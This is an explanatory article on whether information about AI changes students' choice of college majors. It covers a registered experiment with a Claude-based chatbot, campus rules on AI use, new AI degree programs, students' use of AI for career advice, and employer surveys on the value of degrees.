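Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, registered an experiment to test whether information about AI affects what students choose. They plan to recruit 3,000 undergraduates at a large US state university and randomly assign them to two groups. One group will explore an interactive chart that ranks occupations by AI exposure and can ask a Claude-based chatbot questions. The other will see the same occupations in alphabetical order and talk to an ordinary career chatbot. The two groups will spend their time in similar ways, but only the first will receive information about AI.

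The researchers will ask about majors, desired occupations and job expectations before and after. They will then use college records to track students' courses, majors and graduation, and link the survey to later employment data. Unlike Gallup's survey, the experiment won't depend on students' own reports of whether they changed major and why.

The registration describes the study as "in development" and gives no results. It was last updated on 13 April 2026, and the study could run until 2036.

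The planned sample may also be too small to detect small effects. Chuan et al. expect to detect a difference of 0.072 standard deviations, but with 1,500 students in each group, a true effect of that size would reach statistical significance only about half the time. To have the usual 80% chance of reaching significance, the effect would have to be about 0.10 standard deviations. If a third of the comparison group changed major, that would be a difference of nearly 5 percentage points between the groups.

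### Campus rules on AI

While students try to prepare for jobs that involve AI, many of their colleges restrict its use. In the Gallup–Lumina survey, 42% of students said their school discourages AI in coursework, and 11% said their school prohibits it. Another 35% said their school encourages AI with limits, and 7% said it encourages AI without limits. These figures reflect students' impressions, so two students at the same college could give different answers.

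Most technology, business and vocational students said their schools encourage AI use, so the students most likely to be reconsidering their majors because of AI are often in programs that already allow its use.

Many students ignore the restrictions. Price reports that 48% of students whose schools discourage AI use it weekly, as do 27% of those whose schools ban it. Unclear rules are probably one reason, since 52% of students said at least some of their classes lacked a clear policy. In Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI's growth, uncertain future in higher education*, Gallup and Lumina suggest that teachers may be better at telling students not to use AI than at explaining how they should use it.

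A ban on AI in homework can be reasonable, because students need to learn to judge work that AI might later do for them. But it becomes a problem if the college teaches nothing about AI elsewhere. Nearly three in ten students said they received too little AI training, compared with 39% at schools that prohibit AI.

### New programs and a shortage of advice

Some colleges have responded with new degrees. Megaw (2026) reports in *Students Nationwide Rethink College Majors as AI Changes Careers* that the Oregon Institute of Technology planned to admit its first students to a bachelor's degree in AI in fall 2026. The program covers building, deploying and managing AI systems, with practical projects and some ethics. Megaw cites state forecasts that data scientist jobs in Oregon will grow by 32.5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 6.4% for all jobs. But most of the first class will graduate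 around 2030, and ten-year forecasts are especially uncertain for work that AI is changing.

Other colleges add AI to existing majors. At American University, students learn to find errors in AI's answers and to decide when using it is worthwhile. The curriculum also requires work in communication and teamwork. This approach requires less of students than changing majors, and they still have a useful degree if today's tools disappear.

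Colleges can also make changing majors less expensive. Georgia State University groups related majors into seven "meta-majors", so students can take courses that count toward several majors before choosing one. Campus Technology's *Study* (2016) reports that changes of major there fell by 32% and that graduates finished about half a semester sooner. Other reforms at the university may have contributed to these results. The approach suits students who don't know which jobs AI will affect.

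Reliable advice is harder to give. Brown said students have to find their way "without a GPS". Some advisers told Ava Lawless, the data science major considering studio art, that data scientists would be safe because they build AI models, but she kept seeing reports that suggested otherwise.

Many students ask AI for career advice instead. Gallup reports that 35% do so daily or weekly, but it did not ask whether the advice was good. The 35% is almost certainly a share of AI users, not of all students. In the same list, 64% use AI at least weekly for help with difficult coursework, which is more than the 57% of all students who use it for any coursework that often. Since 13% of students never use AI for coursework, the 35% comes to about 30% of all students (0.35 × 0.87).

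### How employers value degrees

Gallup published the first results of its August employer survey in October 2026. *Employers' Confidence in Higher Education Undaunted by AI* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026) reports that nearly half of employers expect AI to make degrees more important over the next five years. *Employers Say AI Will Make College Degrees More Important* (Palmer, 2026) puts the figure at 48%, compared with 26% who expect degrees to become less important. Eighty percent of employers would prefer a candidate with a degree even for a job that doesn't require one.

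Employers' opinion of degrees seems fairly stable. In fall 2025, Gallup surveyed 2,000 employers and, without mentioning AI in the question, found that 74% expected degrees or other credentials to be at least as important in five years. In the 2026 survey, the same share expected that AI would either not change the importance of degrees or increase it. Lumina's mission gives it an interest in such results, but the questions clearly allowed employers to disagree.

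The survey is less convincing on hiring. In it, 34% of employers said AI had increased their entry-level hiring, 23% said AI had reduced it and 42% saw no effect. These percentages count employers rather than jobs. If 34 small firms each hire one more graduate and 23 large firms each hire ten fewer, more firms have increased hiring than cut it, but graduates have 196 fewer jobs. The results are therefore compatible with payroll records that show fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

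The questions also concern having a degree, not the choice of major, so the answers don't show whether a computer science student should switch to nursing. They do give that student a reason to finish a degree in either field, and to be wary of a switch that would make graduating less likely.
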